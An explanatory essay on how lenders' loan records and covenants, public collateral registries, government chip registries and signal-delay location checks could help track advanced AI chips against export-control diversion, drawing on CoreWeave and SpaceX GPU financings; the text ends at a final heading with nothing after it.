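# Using creditors and collateral registries to track AI chips

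## How loans secured on AI chips work

In a loan secured on AI chips, a company borrows money, usually to buy computing equipment, and agrees that the lender can take that equipment if the company fails to repay. The equipment is mostly servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. The typical borrower is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI computing power. These loans tend to run for five or six years, so the lender has reason to track what the borrower bought and who is paying to use it. Governments that restrict exports of advanced chips want much of the same information.

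Many of the public details come from one borrower, CoreWeave, a New Jersey neocloud that started out mining cryptocurrency. It listed on the Nasdaq in March 2025 and files its large loan agreements with the US securities regulator, with some customers' names blacked out.

### From purchase to repayment

A neocloud has to pay for servers before it can rent them out, and the rent arrives over several years. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an investor's essay on the market, gives the modest example of a customer who commits to 1,024 GPUs for four years at $3.25 per GPU per hour, which comes to about $117 million. A lender who trusts that customer can lend the neocloud most of the cost of the servers up front and be repaid from the rent. Lockwood, in notes on CoreWeave's finances, likens the arrangement to a mortgage.

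The neocloud usually borrows through a special-purpose company, which it sets up to hold the financed equipment, owe the debt and take over the customer's contract. In one agreement on file, for example, CoreWeave assigned part of its March 2025 services contract with OpenAI to a borrowing subsidiary. This separation protects the lender because, if the neocloud goes bankrupt, its other creditors will have a much harder time claiming the servers or the customer's payments.

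Next, the special-purpose company pledges its assets. In the $3.1 billion loan that CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) announced in May, the lenders received a claim on substantially all the assets of the borrowing company and its subsidiaries, and another on the shares in the borrowing company. With those shares, they could sell the whole business, with its servers running and its contract in place, instead of removing the servers from their racks. An arm of U.S. Bank acts as collateral agent, which means it holds the claim on behalf of all the lenders.

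Under a delayed-draw term loan, the form CoreWeave uses, lenders commit a total at the start and the borrower takes it in installments. CoreWeave (2026) said it structured the May loan this way to match funding to its GPU deployment schedule. Once the servers are running, the customer's payments go toward the debt. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reviewed seven of the company's loan agreements in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* and found that cash from each deal goes first to that deal's own loan. The same post quotes CoreWeave telling investors that such loans can cover 70 to 100 percent of a deal's capital cost. In the standard design, the customer's payments repay the whole loan by the time the contract ends.

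### Security interests, registries and default

A lender's legal right over pledged property is called a security interest, and the property is called collateral. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Definitions* (2016), the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model commercial law shared by American states, treats a security interest as a right in "personal property or fixtures" that backs a debt or other duty. Personal property here means, roughly, anything other than land and buildings.

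The borrower keeps and uses the collateral, so nobody can tell by looking at a rack of servers that a bank has a claim on it, and a borrower could pledge the same rack twice. Collateral registries address this problem. A creditor files a public notice of its claim, and later lenders search the registry before lending. If two creditors claim the same asset, the one that filed first generally collects first. In the United States, the notice is a financing statement, form UCC-1, which the creditor files with a state government. By mid-2016, 26 economies had modern registries of this "notice-based" kind, according to the World Bank's Doing Business project. In a notice-based registry, the creditor files the fact of the claim and keeps the loan contract private. Anyone who searches the registry can learn who has a claim against whom, but only as much about the equipment as the creditor chose to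 write down.

The loan agreement also contains covenants, which are promises to do or not do certain things while the debt is outstanding. Some are financial. For example, the borrower in CoreWeave's May 2026 financing must maintain a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.35, meaning it needs at least $1.35 of available cash flow for every dollar of principal and interest due. Other covenants can require the borrower to look after the equipment or send the lender regular reports.

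A borrower that breaks a covenant, misses a payment or goes bankrupt is in default. In the May 2026 loan, certain adverse events affecting the main customer contracts also count as default. After a default, the New York statute, New York State Senate's *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*, allows the lender to take the collateral, or to leave equipment in place and make it unusable, without going to court, provided it does not breach the peace. If a borrower breaks an export rule but keeps up its payments, the lender can use these powers only if the agreement makes that breach a default.

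### When the creditor owns the chips

A creditor can also buy the chips itself and rent them out. According to Monitor Daily, a trade publication for equipment finance, the lessor in a true lease owns the equipment and the lessee can only use it, whereas in a secured loan the borrower owns the equipment and the creditor has a security interest in it.

Calling a contract a lease does not make it one. Under New York State Senate's *Lease Distinguished From Security Interest* (2014), the facts of each case decide, but one combination of facts always produces a security interest. The lessee must be unable to cancel its payments, and at least one of these must also hold:

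- The lease lasts at least as long as the remaining economic life of the goods.
- The lessee has to renew for the rest of that life, or has to become the owner.
- The lessee may renew for the rest of that life for nothing or a nominal sum.
- The lessee may become the owner for nothing or a nominal sum.

A three-year lease is in effect a loan if the customer cannot cancel it and can buy the servers for one dollar at the end. An option to buy them at their market value at that time does not turn the lease into a loan.

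This test is hard to apply to AI chips because their economic life is uncertain. Data Gravity notes that CoreWeave depreciates its GPUs over six years and Nebius, another neocloud, over four. A depreciation schedule is only a rough guide to economic life, but on those figures a five-year lease that the customer cannot cancel might be a true lease at CoreWeave and a secured loan at Nebius.

Whether a lease is legally a true lease or a loan affects whether equipment can be traced through public filings. According to ELFA, a trade association for equipment finance, this classification determines who owns the equipment, whether the creditor needs to file a UCC-1, and what happens in bankruptcy. A true lessor does not have to file, although many do in case a court later decides that the lease was a loan.

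Data Gravity's largest example of the leasing approach is the financing of Colossus 2, a data center run by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. A separate company was to raise about $20 billion, including up to $2 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, buy the GPUs and lease them to xAI. Someone who looked up the chips' owner would find that company, and would need to see the lease to learn that xAI was using them.

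### The market from 2023 to 2026

Lenders had made smaller loans against computing hardware for some years before anyone borrowed billions. A $2.3 billion loan to CoreWeave, led by the investment firms Magnetar Capital and Blackstone, set the pattern. CoreWeave (2023) announced it on August 3, 2023, and Milbank (2023), the lenders' law firm, gives the closing date as July 30. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Gets $2.3 Billion Funding as Cloud Firm Expands in AI* (2023), citing a person familiar with the deal, reported that the collateral included Nvidia GPUs. Data Gravity's essay makes a back-of-envelope estimate that 70,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips secured the debt, and cites a reported cost of 11 to 14 percent a year. According to the essay, the new feature was holding the chips and the customer contracts together in one special-purpose company.

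Bigger and cheaper loans followed. In May 2024 Blackstone's funds led a facility of up to $7.5 billion, according to CoreWeave's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis (2024). In July 2025 CoreWeave borrowed at 4 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark US interest rate. In March 2026 it closed an $8.5 billion facility that Moody's rated A3. This was the first loan of its kind to reach investment grade, the range of ratings most insurance companies must stay within. The floating-rate part cost 2.25 points above SOFR. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion helped secure the facility.

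The $3.1 billion loan of May 2026 was the first that banks syndicated publicly, meaning they sold it in pieces to a wide range of investors, who can trade the pieces among themselves. It paid for equipment to serve two customers without investment-grade ratings. Moody's rated the loan Ba2, which is below investment grade, and its interest rate was 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, twice the margin of the March loan.

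In March the lenders could seek repayment only from the subsidiary. In May they also had a guarantee from the parent company, yet they charged twice as much. Data Gravity concludes that lenders price the customer's credit and the length of the contract far more than the resale value of the chips. The essay also reports that a word search of a newer CoreWeave loan agreement found no mention of "appraisal", "residual value" or "loan-to-value". A word search is crude evidence, and *GPU infrastructure*, a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes many lenders as still asking whether they are lending against the hardware, the contract or the wider web of suppliers. The difference in prices is stronger evidence. A lender that prices loans this way has more reason to study the customer than to count the servers.

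The newer agreement, for a $2.6 billion loan in August 2026, tied the loan less closely to particular customers. According to CoreWeave (2026), the loan runs for about five years, while the contracts behind it average about three. When a contract ends, CoreWeave may rent the capacity to another customer that meets criteria in the agreement, so the chips may end up being used by companies the lenders had not heard of when the loan began. In December 2026, however, the company set terms on a further $4.3 billion loan to buy Nvidia equipment for a single contract with Meta (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips*, 2026). By September, Data Gravity had counted more than $20 billion of announced GPU-backed facilities across all borrowers.

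### What governments want to know

The United States requires a license to send advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. To enforce this, officials need to know where the chips are, because a buyer can lawfully import them into one country and then send them to another. Diversion means moving a chip, or giving access to it, to a place or user that export rules forbid. In November 2026 the government, citing the risk of diversion, extended its license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded many US-headquartered buyers (Morrison Foerster law firm alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

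Congress has been considering a more direct approach, the Chip Security Act, which would require some mechanism for checking on exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The options include inspections, statements by the companies and signals from the chips themselves (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In November, negotiators were still deciding whether to add the act to the annual defense bill.

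A chip can also stay where its owner says it is and serve a forbidden user over the internet. Until recently, US rules let Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips rent time on them in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) described this gap and the suspicion that Megaspeed International, a data center company in Singapore, had sold Chinese companies such access. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) announced a rule, in force since November 19, that brings controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipment. Morrison Foerster's lawyers explain that the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any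 country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if only the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a customer's name and address may not show whether the rule covers it.

Lenders already hold some of the information a government would need to track AI chips. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that specific customer contracts secure every delayed-draw loan CoreWeave has filed. The public copies of the March and May 2026 agreements hide the customers' identities, but a lender that prices a loan on a customer's credit has to know who the customer is. Lenders collect this information to get repaid, however, and have little use for it once the debt is paid. Could a government use these records to find out where controlled chips are and who is using them?

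## The case for using lenders' records and loan terms

A government that wants to know where AI chips are could start by asking the lenders that finance servers. A lender usually collects purchase records before it releases any money. Afterwards it can require reports from the borrower, and it can demand immediate repayment of the whole loan if the borrower breaks the agreement. An export agency might need a new law, more inspectors and perhaps new features in the chips to get the same records and powers.

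Working through lenders could also be quicker than legislation. While Congress debated the Chip Security Act in 2026, CoreWeave alone signed or set terms on four large loans, and all four could have included a standard clause on chip location. A loan contract also binds borrowers wherever they put the servers, including in countries where US officials have no right to enter a data center.

Governments could request the records that lenders already hold. They could also get lenders to add promises about the chips' location to their loans, for example by making such a promise a condition of an export license for financed chips. The evidence for both ideas comes mainly from a loan agreement, a lease and an essay on AI finance. None of these proposes that lenders track chips for a government, so the case is an inference from them.

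CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), the contract for the $3.1 billion loan of May 2026, is the most detailed of them. A unit of Morgan Stanley is the administrative agent, so it receives the borrower's documents and passes information to the other lenders. CoreWeave blacked out names, places and some numbers in the public copy. That copy also ends at the signature pages, so it lacks the schedules and report templates listed in its table of contents.

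### What lenders collect before they pay

The agent had to receive signed copies of the two customer contracts and of every data center lease or license before the agreement took effect. Anyone with access to the agent's files could therefore identify the customers and the buildings the servers were meant for. The public can learn much less, because all four entries in the definition of "Data Center Site" are blacked out. Even the full contracts may not show who ends up using the chips. The agreement defines the borrower's services as going to a customer "and such customer's end users", and the borrower does not have to tell the lenders who those end users are.

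The borrower then drew the money in installments, and for each one after the first it had to hand over purchase orders for the new equipment. The orders had to substantially match a schedule agreed in advance, which the public copy omits. A purchase order normally lists the seller, model, quantity and price, so a government could use it to estimate how many chips the loan paid for. A purchase order is weaker evidence of where the chips went, since a company can order goods that never arrive or that it later redirects. When the borrower bought servers from its parent company, the agent also received the parent's invoice. That invoice records a sale within the CoreWeave group, so an investigator would still need to trace the parent's purchase from the manufacturer.

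Lenders have a good reason to check these documents. Apart from fees, they advance 71.42 percent of the cost of the equipment and its installation, so a borrower that invented or inflated a purchase would get more of their money than it was entitled to.

The agreement's "DC Funding Conditions" come closest to a location check. Before the lenders pay for servers, the servers must have been delivered to the relevant data center site, or to a place near it that CoreWeave judges in good faith to be easy to reach. The hall that will house them must have power, and the site must be insured. CoreWeave blacked out one other condition entirely. Networking gear and other extras worth up to 5 percent of the total are exempt. These conditions would let a government link a batch of servers to a building on a particular date, but they apply only when the borrower draws money, so moving a server the next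 day would not affect the installment that paid for it.

For some later installments, the customer also had to confirm in writing (an email was enough) that it had accepted the GPU clusters. The confirmation is useful because it comes from a company other than the borrower.

Within 60 days of each installment, the borrower must give the lenders the serial numbers of the racks it bought. A rack is a cabinet of servers and can hold dozens of GPUs. For individual GPUs, the borrower need only make "commercially reasonable efforts" to pass on any list of serial numbers it receives from either of two companies, whose names are blacked out. An inspector could use the rack numbers to check whether the right racks were in the building, and police who found a stolen rack could use them to trace its owner. But the rack numbers would not help trace GPUs that a thief had removed from the rack. The clause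 also does not require the borrower to give an address for each number.

Together, these documents would in many cases let a government work out that a certain rack went to one of four sites in 2026 to serve one of two customers. That is a decent starting inventory, but it would soon go out of date. The lenders' commitment to fund new purchases ended no later than September 30, 2026, so the last rack numbers were due by November 29, while the debt lasts for years after that.

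### What they learn while the loan lasts

Until the borrower has repaid the loan, it must send the agent an operating report within 30 days of the end of each quarter and a construction and installation report within 15 business days of the end of each month. The monthly report might list which racks are in which hall, or it might give little more than a percentage of work completed. The templates, Exhibits M and N, would settle this, but both are missing from the public copy. If the monthly report lists racks by site, a government would mostly need to obtain a document that already exists; otherwise, someone would have to write a new reporting duty.

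The agent can also make reasonable requests for other information about the borrower's operations. This may be the most useful term in the agreement for a government, because the agent could ask for a list of racks by site without anyone amending the contract. But the right belongs to the agent, acting for itself or for a lender, and a borrower might well argue that a request made for export officials has nothing to do with the loan.

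An independent engineer would be a more reliable source than the borrower. The agreement defines an "Approved Technical Advisor", but CoreWeave blacked out the name, and the articles on funding conditions, covenants and default list no visible duties for the adviser. The public text therefore does not show that any engineer has to count servers.

Insurers are another outside party that could hold useful records. At each installment, the borrower had to provide insurance certificates naming the collateral agent as first loss payee, which means the agent collects first if the insurer pays out for lost equipment. Insurers usually want to know what they are covering and where, so their records could help confirm that expensive equipment was at a site, but they are less likely to identify each chip. The schedule of required insurance might show how detailed those records have to be, but that attachment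 is missing too.

People chosen by the agent may also "visually inspect" the borrower's properties at reasonable times and after reasonable notice. They can visit as often as they reasonably ask, but the borrower pays for only one visit a year unless there is a default. Individual lenders have their own right to visit only during a default. A visitor with the list of rack numbers could confirm that the racks were there, but might not be able to tell whether chips were missing. The borrower must also try to get each data center's landlord or operator to sign an access agreement with the collateral agent, since a right to inspect or seize equipment is of limited use if someone else controls access to the building.

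The duty to report losses is loose. The borrower must notify the agent of damage or loss, including theft, only when the amount exceeds $80 million. If each GPU cost $50,000, including its share of the server, 1,600 could disappear without triggering that notice. A separate clause covers any "material portion" of the collateral, but only if it is damaged or destroyed. The borrower must also report a change in its own "location", but this means its legal location under the UCC, which for a Delaware company is Delaware, wherever its servers are.

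Nobody has to study this paperwork as it comes in. CoreWeave's lenders agreed that the agents need only confirm that the required documents arrived, and that an agent is not considered aware of a default until the borrower or a lender tells it in writing. So a government that obtained the file would have to do most of the checking itself.

### Selling, moving and using the servers

The borrower may not sell, lease out or transfer its assets, with a few exceptions. It can dispose of surplus or worn-out property other than GPU servers. It can also transfer assets among the companies that borrow or guarantee the loan, some of which are Canadian, and dispose of certain "Contributed Assets" under one of its data center contracts. So a borrower that secretly sold financed servers to a smuggler would immediately be in default, even if it never missed a payment.

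The agreement's main articles, from the borrower's opening statements through to the events of default, do not ban moving chips from one site to another. A separate Collateral Agreement, which is not part of this filing, may do so. If it does not, the borrower could finish drawing the loan and then ship servers to another building it controls, because this would not be a sale or lease.

The limits on who uses the servers are tighter. The borrower may sell computing services only in connection with its two customer contracts. CoreWeave left itself an exception, the "Excluded GPU Transaction", and blacked out the words that would show which equipment it covers. Under one of the contracts, the borrower can also propose a replacement customer. The lenders' consent counts as given if they do not object within five business days, or if the borrower decides in good faith that the new customer's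 credit is no worse. A financially strong company with its headquarters in Macau could pass that credit test, even where the November 2026 export rule would require a license to serve it.

The borrower also promises not to use the loan to do business with sanctioned people in violation of sanctions. The countries named as comprehensively sanctioned include Cuba, Iran and North Korea, but not China, the main target of the chip rules. The main articles have separate clauses on environmental and data protection law, but none specifically on export controls. Export controls fall under a general promise to obey the law, which excuses any breach that would not seriously harm the borrower's business, its ability to pay or the lenders' rights.

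How quickly a breach becomes a default gives some idea of the lenders' priorities:

| What the borrower does | When it becomes a default |
|---|---|
| Sells GPU servers without permission | At once |
| Uses loan money in violation of sanctions | At once |
| Fails to hand over rack serial numbers | If it has not fixed this 30 days after learning of it or receiving notice |
| Breaks an export rule | As for serial numbers, and only if the harm is serious enough |
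| Moves servers to another site | Not a breach of the main articles |

An export violation could also cause a default indirectly. For example, if an official order suspended one of the customer contracts, the borrower would be in default unless it found an acceptable replacement within 90 days.

If the borrower defaults, lenders holding more than half of the debt can have the agent demand immediate repayment of all of it, but they don't have to. In the second year they could add a premium of 2 percent, or $62 million on the full loan.

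The sanctions clauses are encouraging for anyone who wants lenders to help enforce export rules. They show that banks are willing to make a breach of a government's foreign policy rules an immediate default, and that a large borrower will accept those terms. Adding export controls to the same clause would take a few lines. Lenders also have some legal reason to want this, since General Prohibition 10, a US export rule, bars anyone from financing an item while knowing of a violation connected with it.

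### Do contracts matter more than licenses?

If a loan agreement decides which customers may use a cluster, officials who look only at export licenses will miss that restriction. David Yu, a finance scholar affiliated with New York University, argues more broadly in *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (2026) that a license only gives a buyer permission to purchase chips, and that financing contracts determine whether anyone builds the data center and who controls it.

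Yu's first point is that a project with a license still needs a substation, a grid connection, cooling water and a bank willing to accept the risk that customers will leave before the debt is repaid. He compares two projects. In Indonesia, two Singaporean banks arranged a loan worth about $378 million for a campus of three data centers. They lent in rupiah, which reduced the risk that a fall in the currency would make the debt unaffordable. In Kenya, a $1 billion project involving Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 stalled over payment guarantees and the amount of power it would need.

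The second point, that ownership is not control, matters more for tracking chips. A country can host a data center, and an investor can pay for it, while somebody else decides who can use the computers and at what price. Yu cites a study of 46 announced AI projects in Africa, worth $12.7 billion, which found that a few global technology companies kept control of the computing. Financing and operating agreements determine who has this control, and they are rarely public. Yu wants governments to ask who can use the computing power and whether anyone can check, and to keep following a project after it is signed, including which customers actually receive capacity.

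CoreWeave's May agreement supports the second point. An export license for the same servers might identify the buyer and the destination, but the loan papers also include the customer contracts and the rules for replacing a customer. Yu does not suggest that lenders should track chips, though. His main concern is whether host countries get a fair deal.

Yu also seems to understate the power of licensing. He writes that in more than twenty years of underwriting he has almost never seen legal permission become a critical bottleneck. His essay appeared in September 2026, two months before the new US license requirements reached Indonesia. DayOne, the developer of the Indonesian campus, has its headquarters in Singapore, so the exclusion for many US-headquartered buyers may not help it. A well-designed rupiah loan will not be enough to get it controlled chips. Loan documents may well be the better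 guide to who controls existing computing power, but licenses still limit what a borrower can lawfully buy and whom it can serve.

### SpaceX and the ban on orbit

Lenders sometimes care where chips go. In an unusual example, SpaceX, a rocket company that also sells computing power and the Grok chatbot, announced a GPU leasing deal of about $40 billion with private lenders on October 26, 2026. SpaceX called the deal the largest committed GPU financing ever (Miller, 2026, *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players*). The chips were the lenders' collateral, and the lenders reportedly sought a clause forbidding SpaceX to launch them into orbit.

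Such a clause would be unrealistic for most borrowers, but SpaceX owns rockets. The clause makes commercial sense because a creditor cannot repossess a satellite the way it can repossess equipment on the ground. It is unclear whether the final terms include the clause.

SpaceX signed the lease on December 1 and disclosed it three days later. By then the deal had grown to as much as $51.3 billion. EconoTimes noted in *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) that this exceeded a $44 billion financing that Goldman Sachs and the investment firm Apollo had already priced. The newsletter Second Order by TKN describes the terms in *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (2026). A company managed by an Apollo affiliate buys the equipment in batches and leases each batch to SpaceX for about five years. SpaceX pays 15 percent of the price before each purchase, then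 repays the rest in 19 quarterly installments with interest at about 8.28 percent.

The newsletter's account of the signed terms does not mention a ban on putting the chips in orbit. It reports that SpaceX selects the data centers and that the filing names none of them. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo*, also found no sites or chip counts in the filing. The public can therefore learn the interest rate on what may be the largest chip financing in history, but not how many chips it covers or which city they are going to.

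The creditor should eventually know more. Each batch has its own lease schedule, which would be a natural place to list equipment and addresses. The deal may also appear in the public registries, even though it is called a lease. SpaceX can buy the equipment for a nominal sum at the end, and if it left early it would owe the whole outstanding balance plus a further charge. If these terms mean that SpaceX cannot cancel its payments, the lease counts as a secured loan under the New York test, and the Apollo company would have good reason to file a financing statement.

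If the orbit clause did survive, it would be a precedent for creditors restricting where a borrower may put its chips, but a narrow one. It would ban only orbit, where the creditor could never recover its property, and SpaceX could still put the chips in any building on Earth.

### What a location covenant would contain

A covenant designed for tracking would also have to cover the buildings. Much of it could be adapted from terms CoreWeave has already accepted. The time limits below are only examples.

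1. **Serial numbers.** Within 60 days of each purchase, the borrower gives the agent the serial number of every GPU, together with its rack and the address of the building. The May agreement already requires the rack numbers. The borrower would also have to update the list when it replaces a faulty GPU, or honest repairs would soon make the list useless.

2. **Approved sites.** The agreement lists the addresses where the servers may be, and the borrower needs the agent's consent to add another. CoreWeave's four data center sites could serve as the first version of this list. The difference is that the servers would have to stay at an approved site for the life of the loan, instead of only being there, or nearby, when the lenders pay.

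3. **Notice before a move.** The borrower tells the agent perhaps 30 days before moving any server to another site, with the serial numbers, the destination and the reason. If the server is leaving the country, the borrower also shows that it has an export license or does not need one. Repairs would need a faster procedure, since a data center cannot wait a month to send back a broken machine.

4. **Proof on request.** The agent can ask at any time where particular chips are, and the borrower has perhaps ten business days to prove it. The proof might be an inspector's report, dated photographs of the serial numbers or a signal from the chip itself, if the chip has that feature. The borrower would also have to report missing GPUs above a fairly small number, in place of the $80 million threshold.

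5. **Default on breach.** Moving chips without permission, or failing to account for them, becomes a default even if the borrower has made every payment. The clause would say so expressly, so that the borrower could not argue that the breach was too small to harm the loan.

The covenant would also need a term allowing the agent to share the list with the government, because borrowers often insist on confidentiality. Without that term, the government would need some other legal power to get the list.

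Default is the hardest of the five to get right. Calling in $3.1 billion because a technician sent a rack to the wrong building would be absurd, and if the borrower knows the lenders would never do it, the threat will not worry it much. A smaller penalty might be more believable, and CoreWeave's agreement already has one that could be adapted. After certain serious breaches of a customer contract, any cash left once the borrower has paid its debts and topped up its reserves goes into a "Cash Trap Account", and CoreWeave's parent company cannot collect it until the problem is over. A location covenant could do the same while chips are missing, and reserve default for borrowers that cannot explain where they went. This would work only until the borrower repaid the loan, because the covenant would then end along with the lenders' claim on the servers, which ends automatically on repayment.

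## The case for a chip registry and built-in location checks

A location covenant covers only chips bought with borrowed money. A company that pays cash has no lender to report to, and if loans came with tracking, smugglers would have one more reason to pay cash. A financed chip may also keep running for years after the covenant ends. A government with its own tracking tools could require the same information about every advanced chip for its whole working life.

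With its own registry, an export agency could also open an investigation the day it finds servers missing, whereas a lender may prefer to say nothing and keep collecting payments. The agency could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. This is much harder to fake than the invoices and other paperwork that lenders mostly collect, because a chip in Shenzhen would take longer to answer a message from Singapore than a chip in Singapore would.

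Supporters of this approach mostly propose two tools, a chip registry and location verification. A chip registry is an official record of who holds which AI chips and where. Location verification means checking, by inspection or a technical test, that a chip is where its holder says it is. A registry needs some check of this kind because the people who report to it may report dishonestly.

### Following a chip through a registry

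*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a registry that would track advanced chips from manufacture to destruction. The registry is part of a larger plan for international AI agreements modeled on nuclear ones, but it could serve ordinary export controls just as well.

Suppose the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes a GPU for Nvidia. The chip gets a unique ID, either digital or physically marked by the factory, and its first entry in the registry. Nvidia sells the chip to a server maker and reports the sale, so the server maker becomes the holder on record. The server maker then reports its own sale to a neocloud, and any later reseller does the same. For the registry to help find chips, the neocloud's entry would also need the data center's address, and the neocloud would have to update it after a move.

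When the chip wears out, its owner makes a last entry in the registry, reporting that the chip has been destroyed. The owner would need to provide some proof, perhaps a certificate from a recycler, because otherwise a smuggler could report a working chip as scrap and sell it.

Under Belfield's second stage, the latest holder in the registry is responsible if a chip turns up where it shouldn't be. Sellers therefore have a reason to report each sale promptly and to be careful about who is buying. This should work well on companies with a reputation and assets to lose, but it would do less to deter a new shell company set up to buy one shipment.

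Inspectors would then audit the registry at random. Belfield points out that they would not have to check every chip, because a data center big enough to train a leading model needs so many. If 2 percent of a site's chips are missing and inspectors ask to see 150 randomly chosen serial numbers, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. This works only if the operator cannot choose the sample or pass off other chips as the missing ones.

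Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough for a minimal registry: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. All six can keep such records, but the list leaves out neoclouds, server makers and resellers. A registry that relied on it would record Nvidia's sale to a server maker but not where the chip went next. It would work best for the largest American technology companies, which are probably among the least likely to smuggle chips.

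A fuller registry would still cover only a tiny part of the chip industry. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips are about 1 in 400,000 of all chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rates chip registries "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. One reason is that few factories can make such chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities made chips more advanced than the 14-nanometer generation.

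Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a tracking system must first locate the chips, through owners' reports and inspections or by watching the factories, and then keep them under observation. For new chips, tracking can start at the factory, but for older ones governments would need something like a census. Lenders' lists of rack serial numbers could help with that, at least for financed servers.

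### Measuring distance by signal delay

Delay-based location verification relies on the speed of light. No signal can travel faster, so a chip that answers a message very quickly must be close to the sender.

The chip holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a number chosen at random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The server uses a matching public key to check that the signature came from that chip, and it records how long the reply took.

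If a server messages a chip and gets a reply after time *t*, and signals travel at speed *v*, the message and reply together covered at most *vt*, so the chip is at most *vt*/2 away. Light in optical fiber travels at about 200,000 kilometers per second. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds allows a round trip of at most 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server.

The chip is probably much closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If signing and network equipment took up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip could be at most 600 kilometers away. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one might mean either that the chip is in China or that the network is busy.

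What a reply time reveals about a chip's location depends on where the server is. Mainland China is well over 1,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server there within 10 milliseconds can't be in mainland China. A chip that replies to a server in Seoul in the same time could still be in Beijing, about 950 kilometers away. China's Shandong peninsula is less than 400 kilometers from Seoul, so a chip in South Korea would need to reply in under 4 milliseconds to show that it isn't in China. With several servers, an inspector can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

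The inspector should also leave a margin, because radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 kilometers per second, and a cheat with a radio link could reply within 10 milliseconds from up to 1,500 kilometers away. A microsecond of delay corresponds to about 100 meters, and a chip 8,000 kilometers away would take about 80 milliseconds to reply. Belfield's figure of a few extra microseconds for a chip diverted from Europe to China must therefore be a slip.

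The system would be cheap. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a software version would need several dozen landmark servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. At $50,000 each, $1 million would buy 20 GPUs. Nvidia's H100 could do the signing in its existing trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps code and data safe from the rest of the computer.

The test has serious limits, though. It cannot show who is using the chip, so it does little to enforce the November 2026 rule on remote access. It also cannot pick out a building from hundreds of kilometers away. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply, so somebody has to find out whether it is broken, in storage or stolen.

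Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the chip's private key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. For example, a cheap computer in Malaysia could sign on behalf of a GPU in China. Ansari rates the software version of the location test as near-term but thinks versions that strongly resist tampering still need research.

Governments could also send inspectors to count chips and install security cameras. Scher and Thiergart note that this could start immediately, although it requires access to the buildings. Inspections can also fail, as one did in the Supermicro case.

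### Security holes and "kill switches"

Some proposals would let authorities disable or slow a smuggled chip. Ansari describes a design by Petrie with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block counts down a usage allowance and disables part of the chip when the allowance runs out, unless the chip has received a new digital license. In a milder scheme from a RAND report, a GPU whose license has expired falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. If smugglers took such a chip to a forbidden country, the government would stop renewing its license.

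Opponents call these features kill switches, and the worry is reasonable, because whoever controls the licenses can shut down the chips. That might be a hacker who has stolen the licensing key or an American administration in a trade dispute with an ally. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote shutdown is political, since many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them. Supporters reply that chips could require approval from several governments, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

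A location check carries less risk because it only reports location. It still adds software that accepts outside messages and handles a secret key, and engineers have often failed to protect such secrets. Ansari lists several attacks on the protected areas of Intel processors, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt. An attacker who broke into the location software might learn where a company's chips are or reach something more valuable.

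Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. According to Ansari, the H100 has identity keys fused into it at manufacture and a startup process that accepts only signed firmware. A location check that uses these features adds less new risk than one that needs new circuits.

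The location check also does not have to be unbreakable. Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do with their equipment, and should expect opponents to vary in skill. An intelligence service might extract a key from a GPU, but a reseller with a warehouse and a freight account probably could not.

The objections therefore seem strong against kill switches but fairly weak against location checks. Foreign buyers still have some reason to suspect that location checks would lead to kill switches. When Foster spoke to Reuters, he was planning a bill that would cover both tracking chips and stopping unlicensed ones from starting up.

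### Nvidia's own location software

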